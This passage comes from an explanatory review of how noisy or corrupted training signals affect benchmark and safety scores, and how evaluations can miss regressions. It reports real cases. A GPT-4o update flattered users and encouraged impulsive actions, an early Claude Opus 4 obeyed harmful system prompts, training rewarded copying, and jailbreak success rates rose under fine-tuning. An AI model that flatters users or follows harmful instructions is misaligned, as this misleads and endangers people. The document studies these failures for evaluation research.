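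They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on 1,000 examples. The version trained on LIMA's data scored 14.7% on GSM8K, and the version trained on math problems scored 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the two models' answers using LIMA's comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the math-trained model 0.24% of the time. This considerably weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, because it shows that a judge can strongly prefer a model that gets far fewer answers right. LIMA's win rates are therefore weak evidence of whether 1,000 examples had brought out everything the base model could do.

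Later training can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's knowledge cutoff and wrote two questions about each. One asked for a fact directly, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They trained the model on the direct questions and then tested it on both kinds.

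| Model | Follow-up questions before | After training on the events |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 37% |
| Model already trained on multi-step questions | 27% | 55% |

The follow-up questions are the better test because the direct questions were in the training data. Both models improved on the follow-up questions, by 25 and 28 points, so both had learned new facts and could combine them with old ones. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that prior reasoning training helps a model take in new knowledge, but with only one follow-up question per event, the three-point difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence for their conclusion is stronger when the event appears in the prompt instead, where the base model reached 34% and the other model 71%.

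These results refute the strong claim that later training can't teach a model anything. They don't imply that corrupted preferences will damage MMLU scores, since every run used supervised fine-tuning on data chosen to teach the tested skill. Raghavendra and colleagues leave the effect of preference training open. A pair of answers that differ only in tone teaches no new facts or arithmetic, though a preference dataset that systematically rewarded wrong sums might make a model worse at arithmetic.

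Chen and colleagues took a different approach and measured how much of a chat model's improvement a deliberately shallow change could reproduce. A language model's last layer turns its final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. They froze the rest of the Llama 2 base model and trained only an addition to that layer:

$$\hat l=(W_b+\Delta W_b)\,f_b(x)$$

Here $f_b(x)$ is the hidden state that the base model computes from the text so far, $W_b$ is its original output layer, and $\Delta W_b$ is the trained addition to that layer. The training made the resulting scores $\hat l$ imitate those of Llama 2 Chat. Because this addition comes after all the other layers, it can favor some words over others but can't alter how the model processes the question.

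| Test | 7B base | 7B, new output layer | 7B Chat | 13B base | 13B, new output layer | 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| AdvBench, harmful answers | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Changing the output layer recovered the entire measured safety gain. Across the two sizes, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness.

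On one word problem, a shallow change in style accounted for most of the improvement, but not for the correct final sum. A customer buys three dozen donuts at \$68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at \$80 and six dozen cheesecakes at \$55. The base model added the three prices and answered \$203. With the new output layer, it worked step by step and found the correct subtotals of \$204, \$160 and \$330, but added them up to \$894. Llama 2 Chat gave the right total, \$694.

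These results suggest that bad labels are a greater threat to safety than to mathematical ability, because a shallow change is enough to produce safe behaviour on these tests. But Llama 2 Chat had both SFT and preference training, so the experiment can't show which stage produced the deeper improvements. The experiment also depends on a narrow definition of "superficial".

### Measuring superficiality in bits

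*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this dispute arises because supporters and critics both write about "knowledge" and "capabilities" without specifying how to measure them. The paper proposes measuring the length of a computer program instead.

A task $T$, in their definition, is a distribution of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. A program $P$ has an average score on that task. The complexity of reaching a score of $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that does so:

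$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

They then give the program free access to a model's weights, $\theta$, and ask how long it still has to be:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use those weights. A program that solves grade-school word problems from nothing would presumably be very long, since it has to understand English and plan the steps. A program that can call a pretrained model may need little more than a good prompt. The hypothesis becomes the claim that many useful tasks have a high complexity on their own but a low one given a pretrained model.

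Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones. Some of their programs put a few examples in the prompt, some fine-tune the model on a small dataset, and some contain added weights. They compressed each program's data using the model itself, then counted the bits in the script and the compressed data, but not those in standard software libraries.

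On GSM8K, the pretrained models began with accuracies between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The program is about the length of a short paragraph, far too short to list the answers. Much of it was ordinary code, since the scripts for the prompting and small-dataset methods take between 2,832 and 3,704 bits before any examples are added. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

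This framework addresses both objections. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that scores keep rising with more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a short program may be enough for a high score even if a still higher one requires much more information. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and their longer programs hardly improved on that. In response to the output-layer experiment, they found shorter programs that scored higher on GSM8K, so an output layer's failure to bring out an ability doesn't prove that the ability was missing.

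The second reply is convincing. The first works partly by making the hypothesis a matter of degree, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how short the program must be or how high its score. SmolLM3's GSM8K score kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, which few people would call superficial. The estimates are also upper bounds, so the search may have missed a much shorter program. And the program's length doesn't account for the search itself, which could draw on 395,000 math examples.

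This scheme easily accounts for facts that a model has never seen. A program that answers questions about last month's news has to contain the news, so adding new knowledge takes more bits than changing the format. The same approach could in principle measure how few bits it takes to make a model behave unsafely, but the study's three main tasks don't include MMLU or a test of safety.

### A small update can also lower a score

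The 4,358-bit result supports the view that the model already had most of the required ability, but it also gives reason to doubt that scores are stable. If half a kilobyte can raise GSM8K accuracy from below 30% to 72%, the score depends heavily on how the model approaches a problem, and bad training could push the model back towards the worse approach.

Suppose a model works through 90% of problems step by step and gets 70% of those right. It answers the other 10% immediately and gets 30% of those right, so its overall score is 66%. If corrupted preferences reward short, confident answers until the model works through only 10% of problems and answers the other 90% immediately, the score falls to 34%. In the earlier formula, only $p(z\mid x)$ has changed, and the model can still solve as many problems as before when it works step by step.

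The URIAL experiment measured a change in the opposite direction, a rise in Llama 2 7B's factuality score from 3.14 to 4.16. The model's weights were frozen, so the whole rise came from how it answered. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier results in which supervised fine-tuning severely damaged Llama 13B's scores. One dataset lowered its MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3, and another lowered its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 36.9 to 2.8.

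They interpret these drops as forgetting, but the BBH score is too low for that to be the whole explanation. Many BBH tasks offer a short list of options, so a model that had forgotten everything but still picked an option should score above 2.8 by guessing. More likely, the model stopped giving answers in a form the scorer could read. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with either a collapsed score or a flat one.

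The formal definition also doesn't guarantee a minimum score. It concerns the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$, and a program that prints nothing can reduce almost any score to zero. A small update can even destroy the model's knowledge. One line of code can set every weight to zero, and no short program can then restore the lost facts.

What matters is whether a short repair can undo the damage. Let $\theta'$ be the weights after bad training, and suppose that $r$ bits of code can turn them back into the original weights $\theta$. It follows from the definition that

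$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta')\le C(T_\delta\mid\theta)+r+c$$

where $c$ is a small constant for joining the two programs. If $r$ is small, every task that was easy to bring out of the original model is still easy to bring out of the damaged one. A repair doesn't have to restore the exact weights to be informative, either. If a brief instruction restores an exam score, the model must still have had the facts.

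Chen and colleagues carried out such a repair for refusals. They took the Llama 2 chat model that had begun to give harmful answers 96% of the time and attached a small linear add-on that adjusts its scores for the most likely next tokens. They had trained the add-on to reproduce the difference between the original base and chat models. The harmful-answer rate fell to 8%, and the MMLU score, 45.6%, was about a point lower than before. The URIAL prompt lowered the harmful-answer rate only to 93%. A successful repair is therefore good evidence that an ability survived, but a repair may fail only because it was the wrong one to try.

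### What would tell the explanations apart

A flat MMLU score after training on bad preferences fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. It fits equally well if the update was simply too weak to do much, or if the usual letter-based scoring missed a decline in the model's written answers. Since all three explanations predict the same result, the result can't confirm any one of them. They do make different predictions about other measurements:

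| Explanation | Letter-scored MMLU after much stronger training | Written answers after ordinary training | Written answers after a short repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only selects a behaviour | Stays flat | May get worse | Recover |
| The update was too weak to do damage | Falls | Change little | Have little to recover |
| Letter scoring misses a real loss of ability | May stay flat | Get worse | Stay worse |

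All three could be partly true, and the evidence on strong updates is mixed. The identity-shift run destroyed refusals but left MMLU scores unchanged. But MMLU scores fell sharply when Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of their Llama models, even when the examples were harmless.

A researcher could try to repair those damaged Llama models by adding a short instruction on how to answer exam questions, with no facts from the exam in it, and give the same instruction to the undamaged model as a control. If the damaged and undamaged models then scored about the same, the drop in MMLU would have come from a change in how the damaged models answer. A gap that remained after several kinds of repair would suggest lost knowledge.

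The same repair would strengthen the test proposed earlier, of training a model with working refusals on randomly flipped and reversed preference labels. Adding a run on clean labels and several lengths of training would separate the effect of the labels' direction from the effect of the update's size. The researcher would measure refusals and score MMLU both by letter and from written answers, before and after the repair. The hypothesis would gain the most support if reversed labels removed the refusals and lowered the MMLU score from written answers, and a short instruction then restored that score. It would lose support if reversed labels lowered the score more than an equally large update on clean labels did, and no repair restored it.

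## When do capability benchmarks move after all?

Capability scores move most when training acts directly on the skill the benchmark tests. Ordinary DPO on good data can lower a mathematics score by seven points, and reinforcement learning with random rewards can raise one by more than twenty. Knowledge scores are steadier, but some DPO runs have lowered those too.

### Losses after ordinary DPO

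The clearest losses are in Mistral 7B models trained on UltraFeedback, the GPT-4-rated dataset. Training on it left the Tülu 2 model's MMLU score almost unchanged. *FocalPO*, which proposes a variant of DPO, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) both report benchmark scores for SFT models before and after DPO. Neither team corrupted the labels for these runs.

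| Reported by | Model | MMLU, SFT | MMLU, DPO | GSM8K, SFT | GSM8K, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FocalPO* | Mistral 7B | 59.7 | 57.4 | 38.8 | 31.8 |
| Pang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 57.6 | 38.5 | 30.5 |
| *FocalPO* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.7 | 66.1 | 75.7 | 75.4 |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 63.8 | 63.4 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

Mistral lost a little over 2 points on MMLU and 7 or 8 on GSM8K. The two Mistral rows share an SFT checkpoint and preference data, so they are closer to a repeated measurement than to two separate findings. The GSM8K scores from Pang and colleagues, like Cai and Li's, seem to come from a sample of 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points. *FocalPO* appears to have used the full test of 1,319 questions, which would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, too small for chance to explain a seven-point drop.

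*FocalPO* connects the decline to the "alignment tax", the general ability that a model loses when developers train it to suit human preferences. But neither Llama model showed much of this loss. The Instruct model's scores moved by less than half a point, and the other model gained 5 points on GSM8K, which could be chance in a sample of 200.

It is also unclear whether Mistral lost any knowledge. In *FocalPO*, the same DPO run raised its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 54.9 to 58.3. A broad loss of knowledge should have lowered ARC as well as MMLU. A change in how the model chooses between options or sets out a calculation would fit the mixed results better, but the scores alone can't establish the cause.

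The training method had a large effect. In the evaluation by Pang and colleagues, the Mistral model still scored 59.7 on MMLU and 39.0 on GSM8K after training with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. Training on UltraFeedback therefore doesn't inevitably lower these scores. Their method, MixDPO, also matched the SFT model on both tests. It runs DPO on the pairs with a clear difference in rating, then supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the 7,387 pairs closest in rating.

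*MixDPO* makes the switch because DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, a weakness known as likelihood displacement, which the paper links to pairs of similar answers. This could hurt mathematics in particular, since two worked solutions often share most of their steps. However, *MixDPO* trained Mistral at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$, while the DPO run in *FocalPO* used $5\times10^{-7}$, so the lower learning rate may have protected the scores as much as the change of method did.

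Safety-only preference training is an older and weaker example. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) trained Falcon 11B, a 2024 model, on 47,077 safety pairs. DPO raised its score on the ALERT safety benchmark from 64.4% to 99.3%. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 25.3% to 26.0%, and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 1.2% to 0.4%.

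The model could barely do the mathematics problems to begin with, so its lower score is weak evidence for the trade-off between safety and mathematics that Alami and colleagues describe. On a thousand problems, it would go from 12 right answers to 4. The drop in its score for following precise instructions is more convincing. IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, lowered that score from 38.7% to 27.4%, while DPO lowered it only to 37.3%.

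None of these losses indicates bad labels, any more than the drops in coding scores did in the Tülu 2 comparison.

### How much training it takes

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found in *Objective Matters* that the amount of training determines which scores differ between training objectives. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K problems with six objectives, including SFT, DPO and SFT with a KL penalty, and stopped the runs at budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. They then attacked each model with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals.

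At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the objectives gave similar attack success rates but different mathematics scores. From about 200,000 tokens, the attack success rates differed too, rising fastest under SFT and DPO. So a short trial run could show which objective teaches mathematics quickest without showing how that objective affects safety.

Two of the objectives produced models that differed little in safety but much more in capability. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary SFT. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model associates such behaviour with the request. At 800,000 tokens, the inoculated model scored 73.5% on GSM8K with an attack success rate of 9.3%, and the ORPO model scored 60.0% with a rate of 8.7%.

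Averaged over all attacks and budgets, Vennemeyer and colleagues' GSM8K-trained models had an attack success rate of 11.5% with the KL penalty, 10.1% with inoculation prompting, and 8.5% with plain SFT. The safety rankings are less clear-cut than the paper's summary, which describes the KL penalty as limiting the growth in vulnerability.

These runs used clean data, and GSM8K was the task being taught, so the 13.5-point gap reflects how well each objective taught it, not the loss of an ability that training didn't target. Even the largest budget is small compared with a real preference stage. If the answers in Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs average 300 tokens, one pass through them covers 156 million tokens, almost 200 times that budget.

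### Why reinforcement learning with checked answers differs

In RLVR, the training tasks can be almost the same as the benchmark, whereas preference pairs probably have little in common with exam questions. Developers may train a model on competition problems, grading its answers against stored labels, and then test it on other competition problems. A wrong label then rewards a wrong answer to the kind of question on the test.

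Most of the experiments below use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of $G$ attempts at each problem and compares them with one another. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are right. With a correct label, the right attempts each get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Now suppose the stored label is wrong, and 6 of the 12 wrong attempts match it. Those 6 get 1.29, and every other attempt, including the 4 right ones, gets −0.77. If no attempt matches the wrong label, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A wrong label therefore does the most harm when it matches a mistake the model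 already tends to make.

RLVR can also change a benchmark score very quickly. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on only eight problems, repeated many times. By the time its training reward levelled off, Qwen2.5-1.5B had gained 32.1 points on MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems. It gained 32.3 points when the eight training problems came from science instead of mathematics.

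Eight science questions can't have taught the model much mathematics, so most of that gain must come from drawing out ability it already had. Some of it may come from learning to give a final answer in the required form, since this was a base model with no instruction training. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which had that training, gained 10.8 points from eight mathematics problems and 7.3 from eight science problems.

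### When a noisy reward still points the right way

Whether a faulty checker helps or harms depends on two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it rewards, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it rewards. The difference between them,

$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR},$$

is known in medical statistics as Youden's index.

If a model answers a fraction $p$ of problems correctly, its average reward is $p\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$. Relative to this average, the expected reward is $(1-p)J$ for a right answer and $-pJ$ for a wrong one. Training therefore favours right answers on average when $J$ is positive and wrong answers when it is negative.

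The table shows three checkers for a model that is right 40% of the time.

| Checker | TPR | FPR | $J$ | Right answer, relative to average | Wrong answer, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes some mistakes | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 | +0.42 | −0.28 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards errors more often | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.12 | +0.08 |

If a fault flips each reward at random with probability $\varepsilon$, then $J=1-2\varepsilon$. This is the same factor that weakened the push from randomly flipped preference labels, and it reaches zero at $\varepsilon=1/2$.

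Wrong stored labels behave differently. Let $\gamma$ be the share of problems with a wrong label, and let $q$ be the share of the model's wrong attempts on those problems that match it. Right answers earn a reward only on the correctly labelled problems, so the TPR is $1-\gamma$. Wrong answers earn one only by matching a wrong label, so the FPR is $\gamma q$. If the model is equally accurate on both groups of problems,

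$$J=1-\gamma(1+q)$$

With 70% of labels wrong and $q$ at 0.25, $J$ is still positive, at 0.125. But training rewards the matching mistakes, so $q$ can rise. At $q$ = 0.6, $J$ is −0.12, and the same data now favour wrong answers. If a model learns individual labels easily, $J$ may turn negative early.

The formula describes only an average. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so a correctly labelled problem still pushes the model toward the right answer at full strength, however many other labels are wrong.

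### Robust to noise, or destroyed by it?

Two papers from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to the clean-label result in most settings when up to 30% of labels were wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) conclude that no current algorithm can make up for poor labels.

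| Study | Source of the wrong labels | Share wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | The model's most frequent wrong answer | Up to 30% | Close to clean labels in most settings |
| Rahman and colleagues | The same | 50% or more | Llama does worse on mathematics and science, as does Qwen on graph problems; Qwen holds up to 70% on mathematics and science |
| Zhu and Kang | Rechecked wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10% | 1.5 points below clean labels |
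| Zhu and Kang | The same | 50% | More than 3 points below |
| Zhu and Kang | The same | 100% | 8.5 to 10 points below |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in database queries | 62% | 5 to 12 points below |

The two teams' noise models differ less than their conclusions do. Both used mistakes that the model itself makes. Rahman and colleagues chose the most frequent mistake, which should make $q$ larger and the noise more harmful, yet they report the greater tolerance. Much of the disagreement comes from the noise rates each team emphasises. Zhu and Kang draw their strongest conclusions from data with no correct labels, while Rahman and colleagues stopped at 90% noise. In mathematics, a loss of between 1.5 and about 3 points at 30% noise would fit both sets of results, and one team could reasonably call it robustness while the other called it damage.

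The experimental designs differ too. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, and their main mathematics experiments used models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Zhu and Kang used a 7-billion-parameter model and a larger set of problems. These differences could change how often a model repeats a given mistake.

The database result is the closest to an ordinary accident. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five base models all did better after training on the corrected set. Human errors in such data can follow a pattern, as when an annotator repeatedly misreads an ambiguous question, so they may not cancel out.

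The training reward gives little warning of these changes. Zhu and Kang report that their model earned an average reward 149% higher on the noisy data, presumably because the labels were mistakes it already tended to make. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Llama's reward curves on mathematics looked nearly the same at every noise level, although its test scores differed.

Noise also mostly makes the gain smaller. In Zhu and Kang's main experiment, the model trained entirely on wrong labels still beat the base model when each had one attempt per problem. A team that compared its trained model only with the base model would see an improvement and might not learn that clean labels would have added about nine points more.

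To separate the effects of format and reasoning, Zhu and Kang ran a control that rewarded any answer in the required box, right or wrong. Training on wrong labels did no better than this control. The gain over the base model may therefore not reflect better mathematics, since rewarding format alone improved scores at least as much.

### Random rewards that raise the score

Benchmark scores can also rise when the training signal contains no information about correctness. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, nearly three quarters of the 29.1 points it gained with rewards for correct answers. Training on labels they believed were all wrong raised the score by about 24 points.

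Zhu and Kang reexamined the supposedly wrong labels and found that many were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. For others, the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They removed 16.4% of the data, and a manual check of 100 of the remaining labels found none that were correct. This weakens the 24-point result considerably, but it can't explain the 21.4-point result from random rewards, because those don't depend on labels.

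In their own test of randomness, they gave each problem a random number as its label, and accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model. A coin toss rewards about half of all attempts whatever they contain, while a random number between 1 and 1,000 rewards only the few answers that happen to match it. Both have a $J$ of about zero, yet the coin toss raised the score and the random labels lowered it. The sign of $J$ predicts the average push toward right answers, but an update can change the model in other ways.

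One proposed explanation of the gain is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Let $r$ be the token's new probability divided by its old one, and let $\epsilon$ be the clipping limit, often 0.2. A positive advantage stops pushing $r$ up once it rises above $1+\epsilon$, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once it falls below $1-\epsilon$.

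With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average until it reaches a clipping limit. Beyond that limit, only pushes back toward the starting probability remain. A token that starts at 0.1 can reach either limit, at 0.08 or 0.12. A token that starts at 0.9 can fall to its lower limit of 0.72 and be pushed back up, but it can never reach its upper limit of 1.08 because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore tends to favour whatever the model already does most often.

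When random rewards make a model use its usual method more often, the effect on accuracy depends on how well that method works compared with the alternatives. Suppose a model uses its usual method on 60% of problems and gets 80% of those right, while its other method is right 30% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 60%. If random rewards raise the use of the usual method to 95%, accuracy rises to 77.5%, even though the model has learned no new skill. If the two success rates were swapped, the same training would lower accuracy from 50% to 32.5%.

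Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to reasoning patterns from pretraining, such as Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to work through a problem in code without running it. They also found that random and wrong rewards often did not help Llama 3 and OLMo 2. This fits the account above, since strengthening a model's existing patterns does little if none of them are useful.

Contamination is the rival explanation. If Qwen2.5-Math saw MATH-500 problems during pretraining, almost any training that makes it more confident might make it recall memorised answers. To guard against this, Zhu and Kang included two competitions from after the model's release, AIME 2025 and AMC 2024. Their wrong-label models also did worse than clean-label ones on the combined AIME and AMC sets, so memorised test problems are unlikely to explain the damage from noise. The comparison doesn't show whether random rewards would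 raise scores on problems the model hasn't seen.

A third view emphasizes how strong the model already is in the subject, and some of the evidence for it is causal. Rahman and colleagues pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then used SFT on worked reasoning. When trained with 70% of the labels wrong, this model improved on mathematics, while the ordinary Instruct version stayed flat or got worse. SFT on worked reasoning without the extra pretraining wasn't enough to produce the improvement. The experiment used wrong labels instead of random rewards, so it supports this view only by analogy.

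The three explanations are compatible. Clipping could strengthen a habit, and that habit could be either sound reasoning or the recall of memorised solutions. An open model such as OLMo 2 would make it easier to tell reasoning from recall, because researchers can search its published pretraining data for the test problems.

Allowing more attempts per problem is another way to test whether a higher score reflects more ability. Zhu and Kang counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. By this measure, the model could solve more problems after training on clean labels and fewer after training on wrong ones. The model trained on wrong labels beat the base model with one attempt but fell up to 6.1 points behind it with more.

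## Can a safety regression pass a standard evaluation unnoticed?

A team that runs only capability tests can easily miss a safety regression, because those tests never give the model a reason to refuse. Adding safety tests makes the team much more likely to notice, unless the prompts leave out the behaviour that changed. OpenAI's tests had this gap in April 2025, when it released a version of GPT-4o that generally tested well but turned out to flatter its users.

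### How small a change each test can show

Suppose a model scores 65% on MMLU's 14,042 questions. If each question is an independent draw, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35}{14{,}042}}\approx0.004$$

or 0.4 percentage points. The difference between two such scores, one from before preference training and one from after, has a standard error of about 0.57 points. A half-point fall is less than one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

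A fall in refusals is easier to detect. If the model refused 190 of 200 harmful prompts before training and 170 afterwards, its refusal rate fell from 95% to 85%. The standard error of that difference is 3.0 points, so the drop is 3.4 standard errors. A test of 200 prompts can therefore reveal a fault that doesn't show up in a 14,042-question exam. Making the exam ten times longer would cut its standard error to 0.13 points, but that would only give a more precise measurement of the small change in the model's knowledge score.

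Both calculations assume independent questions. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a Python library for comparing evaluation results, standard errors can more than triple when the analysis groups repeated answers to the same question. Refusal tests can have this problem because they often contain several wordings of one request. If the 200 prompts were 40 requests in five wordings each, and the model treated all five alike, the same drop would be only 1.5 standard errors.

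### Comparing the models question by question

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models on each question instead of comparing their totals. Let $g$ be the number of questions that go from wrong to right after training, $l$ the number that go from right to wrong, and $n$ the number of questions on the test. The change in the score and its approximate standard error are

$$d=\frac{g-l}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(d)\approx\frac{\sqrt{g+l}}{n}$$

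If 280 MMLU answers go from wrong to right and 350 from right to wrong, the score falls by half a point. The standard error of the paired difference is 0.18 points, so the fall is 2.8 standard errors and probably real. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers lets researchers detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments.

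Pairing also exposes gains and losses that cancel out. An overall score can also hide a loss in one subject. MMLU has about 246 questions per subject, so a drop from 65% to 45% in a single subject lowers the overall score by only about 0.35 points.

Preference training causes a good deal of this movement even when nobody has corrupted the labels. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on ordinary preference datasets and counted "negative flips", prompts where the trained model's answer is worse than the SFT model's. After DPO on HH-RLHF, the model improved overall, but GPT-4 Turbo judged 32.2% of its answers worse than before and 50.0% better.

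That third is a rough figure because the rate depends on the judge. On UltraFeedback, a reward model rated 55.9% of the DPO model's answers as worse, GPT-4 Turbo rated 39.9% as worse, and Llama 3 70B rated 24.1% as worse. A judge would also rate some answers as worse when comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, so negative flip rates overstate the damage.

The same study shows how an average across benchmarks can hide a collapse in one benchmark's score. All the preference training in this table used UltraFeedback.

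| Model | ARC | MMLU | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.2 | 61.0 | 47.0 | 62.5 | 39.9 | 78.3 | 60.5 |
| PPO | 76.8 | 59.9 | 51.5 | 63.4 | 34.6 | 78.1 | 60.7 |
| DPO | 76.3 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 72.7 | 5.5 | 77.7 | 58.6 |

After PPO, the average rose slightly even though GSM8K fell by more than 5 points. After DPO, the model could hardly do grade-school mathematics, but large gains on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag kept the average within 2 points of its starting value. MMLU also fell by 5.5 points in the DPO run, another exception to the usual stability of knowledge scores.

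Zhu and colleagues reduced this damage by adding a penalty that pulls the model back towards its SFT version, but only on examples where training seems to have made it worse. The DPO model then scored 24.7 on GSM8K, still far below 39.9, so the penalty repaired only part of the loss.

Safety scores can hide a regression in the same way. Suppose a test has 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones that look similar. Before training, the model refuses 190 of the harmful prompts and answers 170 of the harmless ones, so it chooses correctly 90% of the time. After training, it refuses 170 harmful prompts and answers 190 harmless ones, still scoring 90%. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card (2025), which describes the models' safety testing, averages results from 150 clearly prohibited coding requests with those from two sets of 50 borderline or harmless ones. Claude Opus 4 scored 88% before Anthropic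 added safeguards, but that figure alone can't show whether the model complied or refused too often.

### What went wrong in real training runs

The most extreme known case occurred at OpenAI in 2019, when a reversed reward sign taught a model to write only sexually explicit text. The model would have passed a fluency check, and nobody noticed the problem until training had finished. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. With such a mechanism, any labeller could have halted the run.

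The same project had another fault that was harder to notice and lasted longer. The researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries were copied from the source. The researchers suspect that raters saved time by checking mainly for copying, since copied sentences are usually accurate. Training had rewarded copying rather than good summarising, and the win rate could not reveal this because it came from the same kind of raters.

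OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in a widely used product. After an update, GPT-4o validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update included a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings recorded what users liked, so this is a case of misdirected preferences, not wrong labels. OpenAI did not isolate the new reward's effect.

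The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI decided to launch anyway because a small group of users had tried the model and liked it.

That trial was very unlikely to expose the problem. It measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that earns high ratings in training by flattering people will earn them in such a trial the same way.

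OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made clear a problem that the tests before launch had missed. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

In Anthropic's case, which involved no corrupted preferences, early versions of Claude Opus 4 often obeyed clearly harmful instructions in the system prompt. This is the text a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. One version, playing a shopping assistant for illegal online markets, looked for sellers of weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts.

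The team restored the dataset but doesn't believe its omission was the only cause, and fixing the problem also took several other changes to training. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early version of the model and advised against releasing it. Anthropic attributes most, but not all, of Apollo's findings to the same obedience to system prompts.

The failure appeared only with custom system prompts, and the model otherwise strongly resisted harmful uses. A refusal test with only ordinary user messages would probably have shown nothing unusual. Anthropic found the problem before release because it ran a much broader set of tests throughout fine-tuning.

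These cases can't show how often safety regressions go unnoticed. They are public because somebody noticed them and the developer chose to describe them.

### Alignment tests can stop a release

Large developers now test much more than capability. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff can use it.

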